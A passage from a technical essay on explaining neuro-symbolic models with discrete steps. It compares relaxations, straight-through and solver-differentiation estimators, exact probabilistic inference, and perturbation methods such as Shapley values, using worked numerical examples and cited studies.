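A relaxation, which is a smooth function that replaces a discrete step and returns the same or nearly the same results, can supply the slopes that NS-VQA's discrete steps lack. Researchers developed most relaxations for training, but explanation has stricter requirements, because many smooth functions match the same discrete step yet have different slopes, and gradient-based methods compute attributions from those slopes.

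### A steep slope in place of the jump

The threshold function returns 1 if $3a + b$ exceeds 2 and 0 otherwise, and integrated gradients gives both of its inputs zero. A sigmoid can replace it:

$$F_k(a,b) = \sigma\big(k(3a + b - 2)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(3a+b-2)}}$$

The number $k$ sets the steepness. On the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), $a$ contributes three times as much as $b$ to the rise in $3a + b$, so the scores are

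$$\mathrm{IG}_a = \tfrac{3}{4}\big[\sigma(2k) - \sigma(-2k)\big], \qquad \mathrm{IG}_b = \tfrac{1}{4}\big[\sigma(2k) - \sigma(-2k)\big]$$

For $k = 1$ they are 0.57 and 0.19. As the slope steepens, they approach 0.75 and 0.25, which add up to the full jump of 1. At $k = 5$ they already match these limits to two decimal places.

The plain gradient doesn't recover this way. At (1, 1) it is 0.31 for $a$ when $k = 1$, but less than a ten-millionth when $k = 10$, because the input then lies on a flat stretch. A very steep sigmoid is also hard to integrate numerically. With $k = 1000$ and 300 evenly spaced points, the scores sum to about 3.3 if a point falls exactly on the jump and to 0.03 if the two nearest points lie equally far on either side of it.

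Switching the inputs one at a time gave all the credit to $a$. With the sigmoid, $b$ gets a quarter of the credit because both inputs rise together on the straight path, and $b$ helps the sum reach 2. Both splits add up to 1, and the threshold function alone gives no reason to prefer either.

### Different smooth functions, different credit

The ratio of 3 to 1 depends on the choice of smooth function. Suppose we add a small wave inside the sigmoid:

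$$G_k(a,b) = \sigma\big(k(3a + b - 2) + c\,\sin(k(a - b))\big)$$

The wave stays between $-c$ and $c$, so as $k$ grows, $G_k$ approaches the same threshold everywhere off the line $3a + b = 2$. On the path, $a = b$ and the wave is zero, so $G_k$ and the plain sigmoid have identical outputs there. But the wave has a slope across the path, and the attributions tend to $(3 + c)/4$ and $(1 - c)/4$. With $c = 1$ the limits are 1 and 0, with $c = -1$ they are ½ and ½, and with $c = 5$ they are 2 and −1. Nobody would choose this function in practice, but it proves that an attribution defined as a limit of smooth functions depends on which smooth functions are used.

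Merrill, Ward and colleagues (2019), in *Generalized Integrated Gradients*, use axioms to make that choice. They worked at ZestFinance, which built lending models, and wanted to explain credit scores from decision trees combined with neural networks. A decision tree branches on conditions such as whether an applicant's income exceeds a certain amount, so each of its jumps occurs at a fixed value of one input. Their method applies ordinary integrated gradients to the smooth stretches of the path and adds credit for each jump. They calculate that credit by approximating the jump with smooth functions that vary only in the direction perpendicular to the boundary. In the limit, the input that crossed the boundary receives all the credit for the jump.

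Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that other sequences of smooth functions would divide the credit differently. They keep four conditions that integrated gradients already meets:

- The scores satisfy completeness.
- The scores for a weighted sum of models are the weighted sum of the models' scores.
- An input that never affects the output gets zero.
- Interchangeable inputs get equal scores.

They then add four more:

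- An input that has the same value at both ends of the path gets zero.
- Only the model's behaviour near the path counts.
- Reversing the path reverses the signs.
- Exchanging the roles of two inputs exchanges their scores, provided the model is continuous between the endpoints.

They prove that only one attribution satisfies all of these for models whose jumps are all perpendicular to an axis. The proof doesn't cover slanted boundaries such as $3a + b = 2$. For those, they suggest assigning credit along the perpendicular to the boundary, which splits it 3 to 1 between $a$ and $b$ in this example, but they don't prove that this is the only acceptable rule.

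Even where the method applies, it can be unstable. Suppose a model returns 1 if $a$ and $b$ both exceed 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and the baseline is (0, 0). At (1, 1), the path crosses both boundaries at once, so each input gets ½ of the credit. At (1, 0.9), $b$ crosses last and gets all the credit, while at (0.9, 1), $a$ crosses last and gets it all. The method also needs a list of all the boundaries, which software can extract from a decision tree but not from every program.

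### Choosing from a list

Softmax is the usual replacement for argmax. A temperature $\tau$ controls how closely it imitates a hard choice:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

If "red" scores 2 and "brown" scores 1, a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. A temperature of 0.1 gives "red" 0.99995, almost the 1 that argmax would give, but the derivative of that probability with respect to its score falls from 0.20 to less than 0.001. The user therefore has to choose between matching the discrete model closely and keeping a usable slope. At a temperature of 1, the next step receives an object that is 73% red and 27% brown, which the discrete model would never pass on.

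Gumbel-softmax extends this to random choices. It adds a random number $g_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$ to the logarithm of each option's probability, where $u_i$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Picking the option with the largest total is equivalent to drawing from the original probabilities. Gumbel-softmax replaces this pick with a softmax. Suppose two options have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and their random numbers are 0.2 and 1.5. The totals are −0.16 and 0.30, so the second option wins, and a softmax at a temperature of 0.1 gives it a weight of 0.99.

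The derivative is taken with the random numbers fixed, so it describes a single draw. Averaging over many draws removes the noise but not the bias, because the average is still a derivative of the smooth model. Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt (2024) therefore classify Gumbel-softmax as a biased estimator in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning*.

### The straight-through estimator

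A relaxation replaces the discrete step with a smooth function in both the forward and backward passes, while the straight-through estimator keeps the discrete step in the forward pass and uses the slope of another function in the backward pass. The simplest version uses a slope of 1, as if the threshold had passed its input on unchanged. Maene and colleagues describe the version for random choices, which replaces the sample with its probability during backpropagation.

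For the threshold on $3a + b$, the simplest version gives a gradient of 3 for $a$ and 1 for $b$ at every input. Integrated gradients then assigns 3 to $a$ and 1 to $b$, a total of 4, although the output changed by only 1. The theorem behind completeness doesn't apply here because the outputs come from the threshold and the gradients come from $3a + b - 2$, and no single function has both.

Using the slope of a steep sigmoid in place of the threshold's slope corrects the total in this example but not in general. Suppose a later step cubes the threshold's result $t$, so that $y = t^3$. The output still rises from 0 to 1, but the attributions add up to about 1.5, because the sigmoid makes half of its rise before the jump, where $t = 0$ and the cube's slope is 0, and half after it, where $t = 1$ and the slope is 3.

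### Three versions of AND

Fuzzy logic needs an AND that accepts degrees of truth between 0 and 1. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) compares three: the product, the minimum (also known as the Gödel form) and the Łukasiewicz form. All three match the logical AND whenever both inputs are 0 or 1. Suppose "object 2 is red" has a truth value of 0.9 and "object 2 is a cube" has 0.6:

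| Version of AND | Result | Gradient (red, cube) | Integrated gradients from (0, 0) (red, cube) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product, $ab$ | 0.54 | 0.6, 0.9 | 0.27, 0.27 |
| Minimum, $\min(a,b)$ | 0.6 | 0, 1 | 0, 0.6 |
| Łukasiewicz, $\max(0, a+b-1)$ | 0.5 | 1, 1 | 0.3, 0.2 |

The explanation that integrated gradients gives depends on the choice of relaxation. The two facts matter equally under the product, only the shape matters under the minimum, and the colour matters more under Łukasiewicz. We can't use the discrete program to tell which is right, because it never receives values like 0.9 or 0.6.

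Some of these forms bring back the flat regions they were meant to remove. For example, the three-way Łukasiewicz AND stays at 0 until the truth values of its inputs sum to more than 2. Three facts with a truth value of 0.6 each sum to 1.8, so the gradient for each fact is zero.

*Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020) criticises the product for giving a weak training signal. When both facts have a truth value of 0.1, the AND is far from true, yet both derivatives are only 0.1. But these small derivatives are accurate as an explanation of sensitivity, because raising one fact's truth value has little effect on the AND while the other stays at 0.1.

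Rules have a similar problem. Training can satisfy "if A then B" by raising B (modus ponens) or by lowering A (modus tollens). *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) reports an unexpected imbalance between the gradients for A and B. For instance, when A has a truth value of 0.9 and B has 0.6, the derivative of the product-based form $1 - a + ab$ is 0.9 for B and −0.4 for A.

### Exact probabilities

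Probabilistic models avoid degrees of truth. Every symbol is either true or false, and the smooth quantity is the probability of the answer. Valentin, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *DPNL*, write it as

$$P(o) = \sum_{x\,:\,S(x) = o}\ \prod_k p_k(x_k)$$

Here $S$ is the symbolic program, $x$ is a complete set of symbols, and $p_k(x_k)$ is the network's probability that symbol $k$ has the value $x_k$. We multiply the probabilities within each set of symbols that leads to the answer $o$ and add the products, a calculation called weighted model counting. The program only determines which products enter the sum, so $P(o)$ is smooth in the network's probabilities even if the program consists entirely of lookups and branches. The formula assumes that the symbols are independent given the input. Marra and colleagues point out that this is a modelling choice and that other neuro-symbolic models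 represent dependencies between symbols.

The four objects in the picture had probabilities of 0.02, 0.95, 0.03 and 0.04 of being a red cube left of the sphere. NS-CL's soft executor adds these probabilities, so its count has a derivative of 1 with respect to each. If we treat the four objects as independent, the answer "1" has a probability of 0.87. The derivative of that probability is 0.83 for object 2 and −0.86 for object 4, because a second red cube left of the sphere would make the answer wrong. The derivatives of the probability therefore show what supports the answer "1", whereas those of the sum only show what would raise the count.

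Maene and colleagues use a formula that gives these derivatives a plain meaning. For a true-or-false symbol $s$ with probability $p_s$,

$$\frac{\partial P(o)}{\partial p_s} = P(o \mid s\ \text{true}) - P(o \mid s\ \text{false})$$

The derivative is how much flipping the symbol changes the probability of the answer, averaged over the uncertainty in the other symbols. A sigmoid's slope does not have this interpretation in general.

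Fuzzy logic can approximate this probability, but its gradient may have the wrong sign. Maene and colleagues illustrate weighted model counting with the formula "($a$ or $b$) and (not $b$ or $c$)", where $a$, $b$ and $c$ have probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.25. The exact probability of the formula is 0.475, and the product version of fuzzy logic comes close, at 0.509. But the exact derivative with respect to $b$ is −0.25, while the fuzzy one is +0.05. The fuzzy calculation treats the two halves of the formula as independent, although $b$ appears in both.

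### The price of exactness

Forty true-or-false symbols have about a trillion combinations. Maene and colleagues prove that computing the exact derivatives is #P-complete, as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Approximating them to within a small relative error with high probability is still NP-hard. No known method is fast in every case, but many problems have structure that makes them manageable.

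Valentin and colleagues exploit such structure by searching over groups of combinations. An oracle checks whether all or none of the combinations in a group lead to the answer, and the search divides only the undecided groups. On sums of multi-digit numbers, this method handled numbers with seven or more digits, where ProbLog, the exact reasoning system behind DeepProbLog, timed out. A second version stops early and returns guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the probability. Each derivative is a difference between two such probabilities, so bounds on both would also bound the derivative.

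Cheaper approximations vary a lot in quality. Maene and colleagues compared several with the exact gradient on formulas from three years of a model-counting competition and on ROAD-R, an easier set of rules for self-driving cars. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 if two gradients have the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular:

| Approximation | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | ROAD-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
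| Product version of fuzzy logic | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Gumbel-softmax | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Straight-through | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Minimum version of fuzzy logic | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

The minimum does badly because it gives every variable except one a gradient of zero. The probabilities in this test were centred on ½, as in an untrained network, so the table is a harsh test of methods for explaining a trained one. As a network grows confident, one combination of symbols tends to dominate the sum, and Maene and colleagues prove that a good approximation can then be feasible. But in the worst case, the network must already be confident and right about nearly all the symbols. Uncertain answers are therefore still the hardest to explain, though they are probably the ones a user most wants explained.

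### A network that imitates the program

Instead of rewriting a program in smooth form, one can train a neural network to imitate it. In *Neural Network Gradient-Based Learning of Black-Box Function Interfaces*, Jacovi, Hadash and colleagues (2019) train one network to extract the program's arguments from raw input and another to predict the program's output. Gradients pass through the second network during training, and the real program replaces it in use.

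In one of their tasks, the model receives images of two to four handwritten digits, which together give a position in a table of digits, and has to output the entry at that position. With four digits, the imitator predicted the right entry only 70% of the time. The first network still learned to read single digits with 98.6% accuracy, and when the real table replaced the imitator, the whole model was right 95% of the time.

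Then Jacovi and colleagues replaced the table with a random new one without retraining. The version with the real lookup stayed at 95% to 97% accuracy, while the version with the imitator fell to about 10%, no better than guessing. A gradient through the imitator would still reflect the old table.

A more accurate imitator doesn't guarantee accurate slopes. Adding $0.001\sin(5000x)$ to a function changes its output by at most 0.001 but its slope by up to 5. The program also takes only whole digits as input, so its outputs don't constrain how the imitator behaves between them, much as the three versions of AND agree only at 0 and 1. Jacovi and colleagues also found that an overconfident imitator passed back very small gradients. They fixed this by penalising confidence, which helps training but would make the size of an attribution depend partly on the penalty.

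Saldyt and Kambhampati (2024), in *Augmenting Language Models With Composable Differentiable Libraries*, avoid imitation errors by compiling the program directly into differentiable operations, which they attach to the language model Llama 3.2. Their differentiable computer runs all instructions and branches at once and weights the results by probability. If every choice has a probability of 0 or 1, the computer does exactly what the ordinary program does. They found the approach worked best for shallow, highly parallel algorithms.

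### Enough for training, enough for explanation?

Marra and colleagues call it a misconception that the symbolic part must be differentiable and cite DPNL and EM-NeSy as counterexamples. Both were designed for training, but their gradients can also explain an answer.

For DPNL this follows because the probability $P(o)$ is smooth. It is less obvious for EM-NeSy, which treats the symbols' probabilities given the correct answer as constants and passes no derivative through the reasoning. But Seibt, De Raedt and Marra (2026) prove in *EM-NeSy* that the method's gradient equals the end-to-end gradient when the inference is exact.

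The self-driving car shows why. The network gave a red light a probability of 0.9 and a pedestrian 0.2, so the probability of stopping was 0.92. Given that stopping was correct, the probability of a red light is $0.9/0.92 = 0.978$. The method of Seibt and colleagues then gives the derivative of the log-probability of stopping with respect to the red light as

$$\frac{0.978}{0.9} - \frac{0.022}{0.1} \approx 0.87$$

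Differentiating directly gives $0.8/0.92$, also 0.87. For an explanation, one would condition on the model's own answer instead of a training label. These methods can therefore be used for both training and explanation if the inference is exact and the user wants to explain the probability of an answer.

The same doesn't hold for training methods in general. Training combines gradients from many examples over many steps, so a gradient that is only roughly right can still reduce the error. An explanation is a claim about one output of a finished model, and no later step corrects it. The imitator was accurate enough to train a network to read digits, but it gave the wrong table entry for 30% of inputs, so its gradient would often explain an answer the program did not give. Marra and colleagues also mention methods that construct a substitute gradient from extra runs of a solver. That substitute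 may train the network well without being the derivative of any output the user sees.

Differentiability alone doesn't make a model interpretable. *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (Richards, Yaros and colleagues, 2025) compared models built with Scallop to purely neural ones on robustness, calibration and interpretability. It counted a model as more interpretable if it had intermediate symbols and a trace, so the neuro-symbolic models were more interpretable by definition. It didn't measure whether people understood those models better or whether gradient-based attributions were accurate.

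Richards and colleagues got their most informative result by plotting the symbols. In the Pathfinder task, a model must decide whether a path connects two dots, and the neural part predicts where the dots and connections are. These predictions formed nearly the same pattern for every image, with a single dot switching on or off to give the answer. Plotting them exposed this shortcut without any attribution, even though the model was differentiable from end to end. The accuracy of about 73% didn't reveal the shortcut, because the neural model's accuracy was the same. Small deliberate changes to the images removed 97% to 99% of the neuro-symbolic models' accuracy, compared with 71% of the neural model's.

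### When the smooth explanation carries over

The simplest case is a deployed model that computes the smooth function itself and makes a discrete choice only at the end. For example, DeepProbLog can calculate a probability for each answer and report the most probable one. An attribution of that probability explains a number the deployed model used, just as an attribution of an image classifier's class score does.

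If the deployed executor is discrete, the smooth model must at least give the same outputs as the executor at the input and the baseline. Otherwise the attributions add up to a different change in output from the executor's. The sigmoid with the added wave shows that even agreement along the whole path doesn't determine how that change is split among the inputs. A user can steepen the slope, try another reasonable relaxation, and keep only the conclusions that still hold. No ranking of "red" and "cube" holds under all three versions of AND.

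Exact probabilities do better at the level of symbols. As the network approaches certainty about every symbol, the derivative approaches the change in the discrete program's output when one symbol is flipped. For the answer "1" in the picture with four objects, the derivative tends to 1 for object 2 and −1 for object 4, because removing the only red cube (object 2) or adding a second one (object 4) would change the count. Rerunning the program with either symbol flipped shows the same change, so here the smooth explanation also explains the discrete executor.

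This agreement doesn't extend to the pixels. A network that is certain of its labels has saturated, so a user would turn to integrated gradients. That method follows a path from a black picture through half-dark images, where the network is uncertain of the labels. On those images, the product, the minimum and the exact probability can have different slopes, so the pixel map depends on which one the user chose.

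## Can changing the inputs and watching the output stand in for the gradient?

Every relaxation adds slopes that the discrete model doesn't have. A perturbation estimate avoids this by changing an input, running the model again and recording how the output changes. It uses only inputs and outputs, so a threshold or a Python program inside the model can't block it. In the comparison by Nielsen and colleagues, a gradient method requires information about the model's inner workings, while a perturbation method requires only the input and a pattern for altering it. Perturbation therefore works on a proprietary model that returns only its answer. But the user still has to decide how to alter the input, and the estimate depends a good deal on that choice.

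The function that returns 1 if $3a + b$ exceeds 2 shows how much.

### Small steps and whole removals

The simplest perturbation estimate is the finite difference, which moves one input by a step $h$ and divides the change in output by the step:

$$\frac{F(a, b) - F(a - h, b)}{h}$$

At (1, 1), the output stays at 1 for every step shorter than ⅔, so the estimate is 0. At $h = ⅔$ the sum falls to exactly 2, the output drops to 0 and the estimate rises to 1.5. The estimate then shrinks as the step grows, to 1 at $h = 1$ and 0.5 at $h = 2$. On a smooth function, a shorter step gives a better estimate of the slope until rounding errors take over. Here a short step gives the true slope of 0, which is useless, and a long one gives the height of the jump divided by the step size, which the user chose.

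Occlusion sets one input to its baseline value and measures how much the output changes, so it needs no gradient. For an image, this can mean covering a patch with a grey square. With a baseline of (0, 0), setting $a$ to 0 switches the output off, so $a$ scores 1. Setting $b$ to 0 leaves the sum at 3 and the output on, so $b$ scores 0.

These scores have a clear meaning, but they don't always add up to the change in output. If we raise the threshold to 3.5, removing either input switches the output off. Both inputs score 1, for a total of 2, although the output rose by only 1 from the baseline. If we lower the threshold to 0.5, either input is enough on its own, so removing one changes nothing and both score 0. The second case is more worrying in practice. A photograph may contain two patches that are each enough for the label "dog", and occluding them one at a time would suggest that neither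 matters.

### Shapley values

Shapley values repair the total. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players, and they are the game-theoretic method that switches inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time. If $F(S)$ is the output when the inputs in the set $S$ have their actual values and the others have their baseline values, the score of input $i$ among $n$ inputs is

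$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[F(S \cup \{i\}) - F(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$. With two inputs there are two orders, so

$$\phi_a = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(1,0) - F(0,0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(1,1) - F(0,1)\big]$$

For the threshold of 2, both brackets are 1 and the Shapley values are (1, 0). For the threshold of 3.5, $a$ and $b$ each change the output only when they come second, so the values are (½, ½). In each order, the changes add up to the actual output minus the baseline output, so Shapley values satisfy completeness for any function, with or without jumps.

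Shapley values also involve a relaxation. Suppose that $a$ takes its actual value with probability $p$ and its baseline value otherwise, and that $b$ independently does the same with probability $q$. The expected output is a smooth function $f(p, q)$. For the threshold of 2, it is $p$, because only $a$ matters. For the threshold of 3.5, it is $pq$, because both inputs must be on. Integrated gradients on these functions, from (0, 0) to (1, 1), gives (1, 0) and (½, ½), which are the Shapley values. Guillermo Owen proved in 1972 that this match holds for any number of inputs. Shapley values are therefore the integrated gradients of one particular relaxation, in which inputs switch on at random. The sigmoid's 3 to 1 split came from a different relaxation, in which the inputs increase together.

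### A slope from outputs alone

Averaging over noise gives something closer to a gradient. As in SmoothHess, let $h(x) = \mathbb{E}[F(x + \delta)]$ be the output averaged over Gaussian shifts, independent for each input and with standard deviation $\sigma$ (the width of the noise). For the threshold, $h$ is the probability that the output is still 1 after the shift. This probability changes smoothly as the input moves, and its slope is

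$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_i} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\delta_i\,F(x + \delta)\big] = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\delta_i\,\big(F(x + \delta) - F(x)\big)\big]$$

The right side contains no derivative of $F$, whereas SmoothHess requires one at every shifted point. The formula works because moving $x$ only moves the bell curve from which the shifted inputs are drawn. We therefore differentiate the bell curve, which is smooth, so the formula holds even if $F$ has jumps. The second version subtracts the unshifted output, which doesn't change the average because the shifts average zero.

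With $\sigma = 0.5$ at (1, 1), a shift of (−0.7, −0.2) lowers the sum to 1.7 and the output from 1 to 0, so this draw contributes $-0.7 \times (-1)/0.25 = 2.8$ to the slope for $a$ and 0.8 to the slope for $b$. A shift of (0.3, −0.4) raises the sum to 4.5 but leaves the output at 1, so it contributes nothing. About one draw in ten crosses the threshold, and over many draws the contributions average about 0.34 for $a$ and 0.11 for $b$.

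With a width of 0.1, the threshold is more than six standard deviations away, so practically no draw reaches it and the true slopes are below a hundred-millionth. The second version of the formula returns exactly 0 unless a draw crosses the threshold. The first version multiplies each shift by the output, which is 1, and divides by 0.01. As a result, its typical error is still about 0.1 after 10,000 draws, and a user could mistake that for a real effect.

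The ratio between the slopes is 3 to 1 at any width, as with the sigmoid, because $h$ depends on the inputs only through $3a + b$. The absolute size depends on how far the input lies from the threshold compared with the width of the noise. These estimates don't contradict each other, since they answer different questions:

| Estimate at (1, 1) for ($a$, $b$) | Threshold 2 | Threshold 3.5 | Question it answers |
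|---|---|---|---|
| Finite difference, step 0.01 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Would a slight change to this input alter the output? |
| Gaussian noise, width 0.5 | (0.34, 0.11) | (0.72, 0.24) | If noise blurs all the inputs, how fast does the chance of an output of 1 rise with this input? |
| Occlusion | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | Would the output change if only this input went back to its baseline? |
| Shapley values | (1, 0) | (½, ½) | How much does this input add on average when inputs switch on in random order? |

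### Joint effects without a second derivative

Four runs are enough to measure how two inputs act together:

$$\Delta_{ab} = F(1,1) - F(1,0) - F(0,1) + F(0,0)$$

This is the effect of $a$ when $b$ is on, minus the effect of $a$ when $b$ is off. For the threshold of 2 it is $1 - 1 - 0 + 0 = 0$, because $a$ alone determines the output. For the threshold of 3.5 it is $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$, which is the whole change in output. For the threshold of 0.5, where either input alone turns the output on, it is $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$.

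The expression is the discrete counterpart of the mixed derivative. For a smooth function, it equals the mixed derivative added up over the rectangle between the baseline and the input:

$$\Delta_{ab} = \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial a\,\partial b}\,da\,db$$

For a threshold, the right-hand side is zero, but the left-hand side can be nonzero. The same happens with $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, whose Hessian is zero almost everywhere but whose discrete interaction between (0, 0) and (1, 1) is 1. With the random switching behind Shapley values, $\Delta_{ab}$ exactly equals the mixed derivative of $f(p, q)$, even for functions with jumps.

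The discrete interaction depends on both the input and the baseline. With the threshold of 2, it is 0 at (1, 1) but 1 at (0.5, 1), where $a$ alone no longer reaches the threshold. It also differs from a local measure, the mixed derivative, which can be estimated from outputs alone by adding Gaussian noise $\delta$ to the input, averaging $\delta_a\delta_b F(x + \delta)$ and dividing by $\sigma^4$. With the threshold of 3.5 and $\sigma = 0.5$, this derivative is −0.14 at (1, 1), although the discrete interaction is +1. The signs differ because the sum at (1, 1) is already above the threshold, so increasing one input reduces the effect of the other, whereas starting from (0, 0), both inputs are needed to reach the threshold.

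Changing one input at a time can miss joint effects in a real classifier. In *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Wang and colleagues (2018) used a constraint solver to find pixel changes that alter the output of a small ReLU network that classifies handwritten digits. In one image of a 3, only one of the 784 pixels could change the label on its own. They then tested the 741 pairs among the 39 most important pixels and found 93 that could change the label. Of these, 38 include that pixel, and the other 55 consist of two pixels that can't change the label separately.

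The search allowed only changes that left every ReLU on the same side of zero. Within that limit, the class scores are linear in the pixels, so their mixed derivatives are zero. The joint effects must therefore come from the final choice of the highest score, as with the threshold of 3.5, which two pushes reach together but neither reaches alone. A single pixel might still have changed the label by switching a ReLU, but the search excluded such changes. First-order scores helped to find the pairs. For nine of the ten digits, Gopinath and colleagues found a pair that worked among the six formed by the four top-ranked pixels.

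### Running a solver twice

Perturbing inputs one at a time wastes most of the runs when a model contains a combinatorial solver, a program that takes a list of costs and returns the cheapest valid combination. A route planner is an example. On a map of 30 by 30 cells there are 900 costs, so a finite-difference gradient takes 901 runs, and nearly all of them return the same route. Vlastelica, Paulus and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiation of Blackbox Combinatorial Solvers*, reduce this to one extra run by changing all the costs at once in a well-chosen direction. They designed the method, black-box differentiation, to train a neural network that feeds costs to the solver:

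1. Run the solver on the costs $w$. The solution $y$ is a list with 1 for every cell on the route and 0 for every other cell.
2. Compute the error $L$ of that solution and differentiate it with respect to $y$.
3. Change the costs to $w' = w + \lambda\,\frac{dL}{dy}$, which makes the cells that raised the error more expensive.
4. Run the solver on $w'$ to get a second solution, $y_\lambda$.
5. Pass $(y_\lambda - y)/\lambda$ back to the network as the gradient for the costs.

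Suppose there are two routes, with costs 2 and 3, and the second is correct. The solver picks the first, so $y = (1, 0)$. If the error is the number of wrong entries, its derivative is (1, −1). With $\lambda = 0.4$ the new costs are 2.4 and 2.6, the solver picks the same route, and the gradient is zero. With $\lambda = 1$ the costs are 3 and 2, the solver switches, and the gradient is (−1, 1). Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the cost of the first route and lowers that of the second. With $\lambda = 2$ the gradient points the same way but is half as large. As with the finite difference, the estimate is zero until the step is large enough to cross the jump, then shrinks as the step grows.

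Vlastelica and colleagues prove that the result is the exact gradient of a different function, one that connects the flat levels of the true error with slopes. They describe $\lambda$ as a trade-off between "informativeness of the gradient" and "faithfulness to the original function". In the example with $\lambda = 1$, the substitute function equals 1 where the true error is 2. Some mismatch like this is unavoidable, because a function that equals the true error throughout a neighbourhood must be just as flat there. For training, they used $\lambda$ values of about 10 to 20 and found that the choice was not critical.

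In one task, the network with the solver was trained on pictures of terrain from the game *Warcraft II* and the correct shortest paths, but never saw the costs of the terrain. On new 30-by-30 maps, it found a lowest-cost path 94.0% of the time, while an ordinary ResNet18 never did. In another task, the network received the flags of 40 countries and had to produce the shortest tour of their capitals. It got the whole tour right in 96.7% of cases, while ResNet18 never did, and in the process it learned where the capitals lie on the globe.

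Successful training is weak evidence that the gradients are informative, though. *Differentiating Through Integer Linear Programs with Quadratic Regularization and Davis-Yin Splitting* (2023) notes that the terrain costs take only four well-separated values, so a method that learns them roughly will do well. *Backpropagation through Combinatorial Algorithms* (2022) skips the second solver run and treats the solver as the identity function in the backward pass, apart from a change of sign and a projection. This also trains networks competitively, which suggests that training can succeed with gradients that carry little information about what the solver would do.

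### I-MLE

Implicit maximum likelihood estimation, or I-MLE, adds noise to the same idea. Mathias Niepert, Pasquale Minervini and Luca Franceschi introduced it in *Implicit MLE* (2021), also for training. Here the network gives a score $\theta$ to each possible part of a solution, and the solver looks for the highest total instead of the lowest cost. The procedure draws random noise $\epsilon$, runs the solver on $\theta + \epsilon$ to get a solution $z$, and differentiates the rest of the model, $f$, with respect to $z$. It then shifts the scores against that derivative and runs the solver again with the same noise. The estimate is the average over several draws of

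$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\Big[\mathrm{Solver}(\theta + \epsilon) - \mathrm{Solver}\big(\theta + \epsilon - \lambda\nabla_z f(z)\big)\Big]$$

The noise helps with the flat stretches. In the example with two routes, a $\lambda$ of 0.4 was too small to make the solver switch. With noise in the costs, some draws bring the two routes close enough that the same shift does make it switch, so the average is no longer zero. The estimate is for the expected result of a random choice, and black-box differentiation is essentially the special case without noise. *Learning with Differentiable Perturbed Optimizers* (2020) also perturbs the costs, but averages the solutions themselves, so that a path becomes a smooth function of the terrain. A model trained this way learned to predict the *Warcraft* paths accurately after a few passes through the data. *Newton Losses* (2024) calls such random perturbation stochastic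 smoothing and describes it as a way to relax a shortest-path algorithm.

*Adaptive Perturbation-Based Gradient Estimation for Discrete Latent Variable Models* (Minervini, Franceschi and Niepert, 2022) compared I-MLE with the true gradient on a problem small enough for the true gradient to be computed. With a well-chosen step size $\lambda$, I-MLE gave a better estimate from 1,000 samples than a policy-gradient method gave from 100,000. But the estimate approaches zero as $\lambda$ does, and a large $\lambda$ adds bias. The paper's adaptive version raises or lowers $\lambda$ during training until, on average, about one entry of the gradient per example is nonzero. It can also step in both directions and divide the difference by $2\lambda$, which is more accurate for smooth functions. On the test problem, the adaptive version used far fewer samples than the other methods and came closer to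 the true gradient.

They also used the estimators to train a network that explains its own ratings. It reads a beer review, selects a few words and predicts the rating from those words alone. When the network selected five words for aroma, 62.1% of them were among the words that human annotators had marked if it was trained with the adaptive estimator stepping in both directions. The figure was 53.7% for the original I-MLE, 44.6% for the straight-through estimator and only 44.7% for the adaptive estimator with a one-sided step. These figures measure agreement with people, which makes an explanation plausible. The prediction does depend only on the selected words, but the gradient was used only in training and doesn't explain any individual rating.

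Black-box differentiation and I-MLE could in principle also explain a network's output. To explain why a route passes through a certain cell, one would differentiate "the route contains this cell" instead of an error. The method then raises that cell's cost and recomputes the route. If the route changes, cells only on the old route get $-1/\lambda$, cells only on the new route get $1/\lambda$, and all others get 0. These scores show which cells' costs affect the choice between the two routes, but they can't rank those cells because all the nonzero scores have the same size.

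Both methods also need a smooth model after the solver, because step 2 differentiates that model. They therefore can't be applied to NS-VQA as a whole. They could handle picking the label with the highest score, which is a small optimisation problem, but the Python executor that comes next has no derivative with respect to the labels. Changing a label and rerunning the executor does work, because that needs only the answer.

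### Too many runs

Exact Shapley values need the output for all $2^n$ combinations of actual and baseline inputs. The object table in the NS-VQA example has 20 entries, so it needs 1,048,576 runs of the executor. That is feasible for a short Python program, but the pixels of a photograph would need far too many runs, so users group pixels into patches or sample a limited number of orders. With 1,000 random orders, the table takes about 20,000 runs. If each order gives an entry an effect of 0 or 1, the typical error of its score is then at most 0.016. Measuring joint effects takes even more work, because 784 pixels form 306,936 pairs.

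The noise formula needs many runs even with two inputs. In the threshold example with a noise width of 0.5, reducing the typical error for $a$ to 0.01 takes about 11,000 runs if we subtract the unshifted output and about 27,000 if we don't. Wider noise would cross the threshold more often, but the estimate would then describe a larger neighbourhood, where the model may behave differently.

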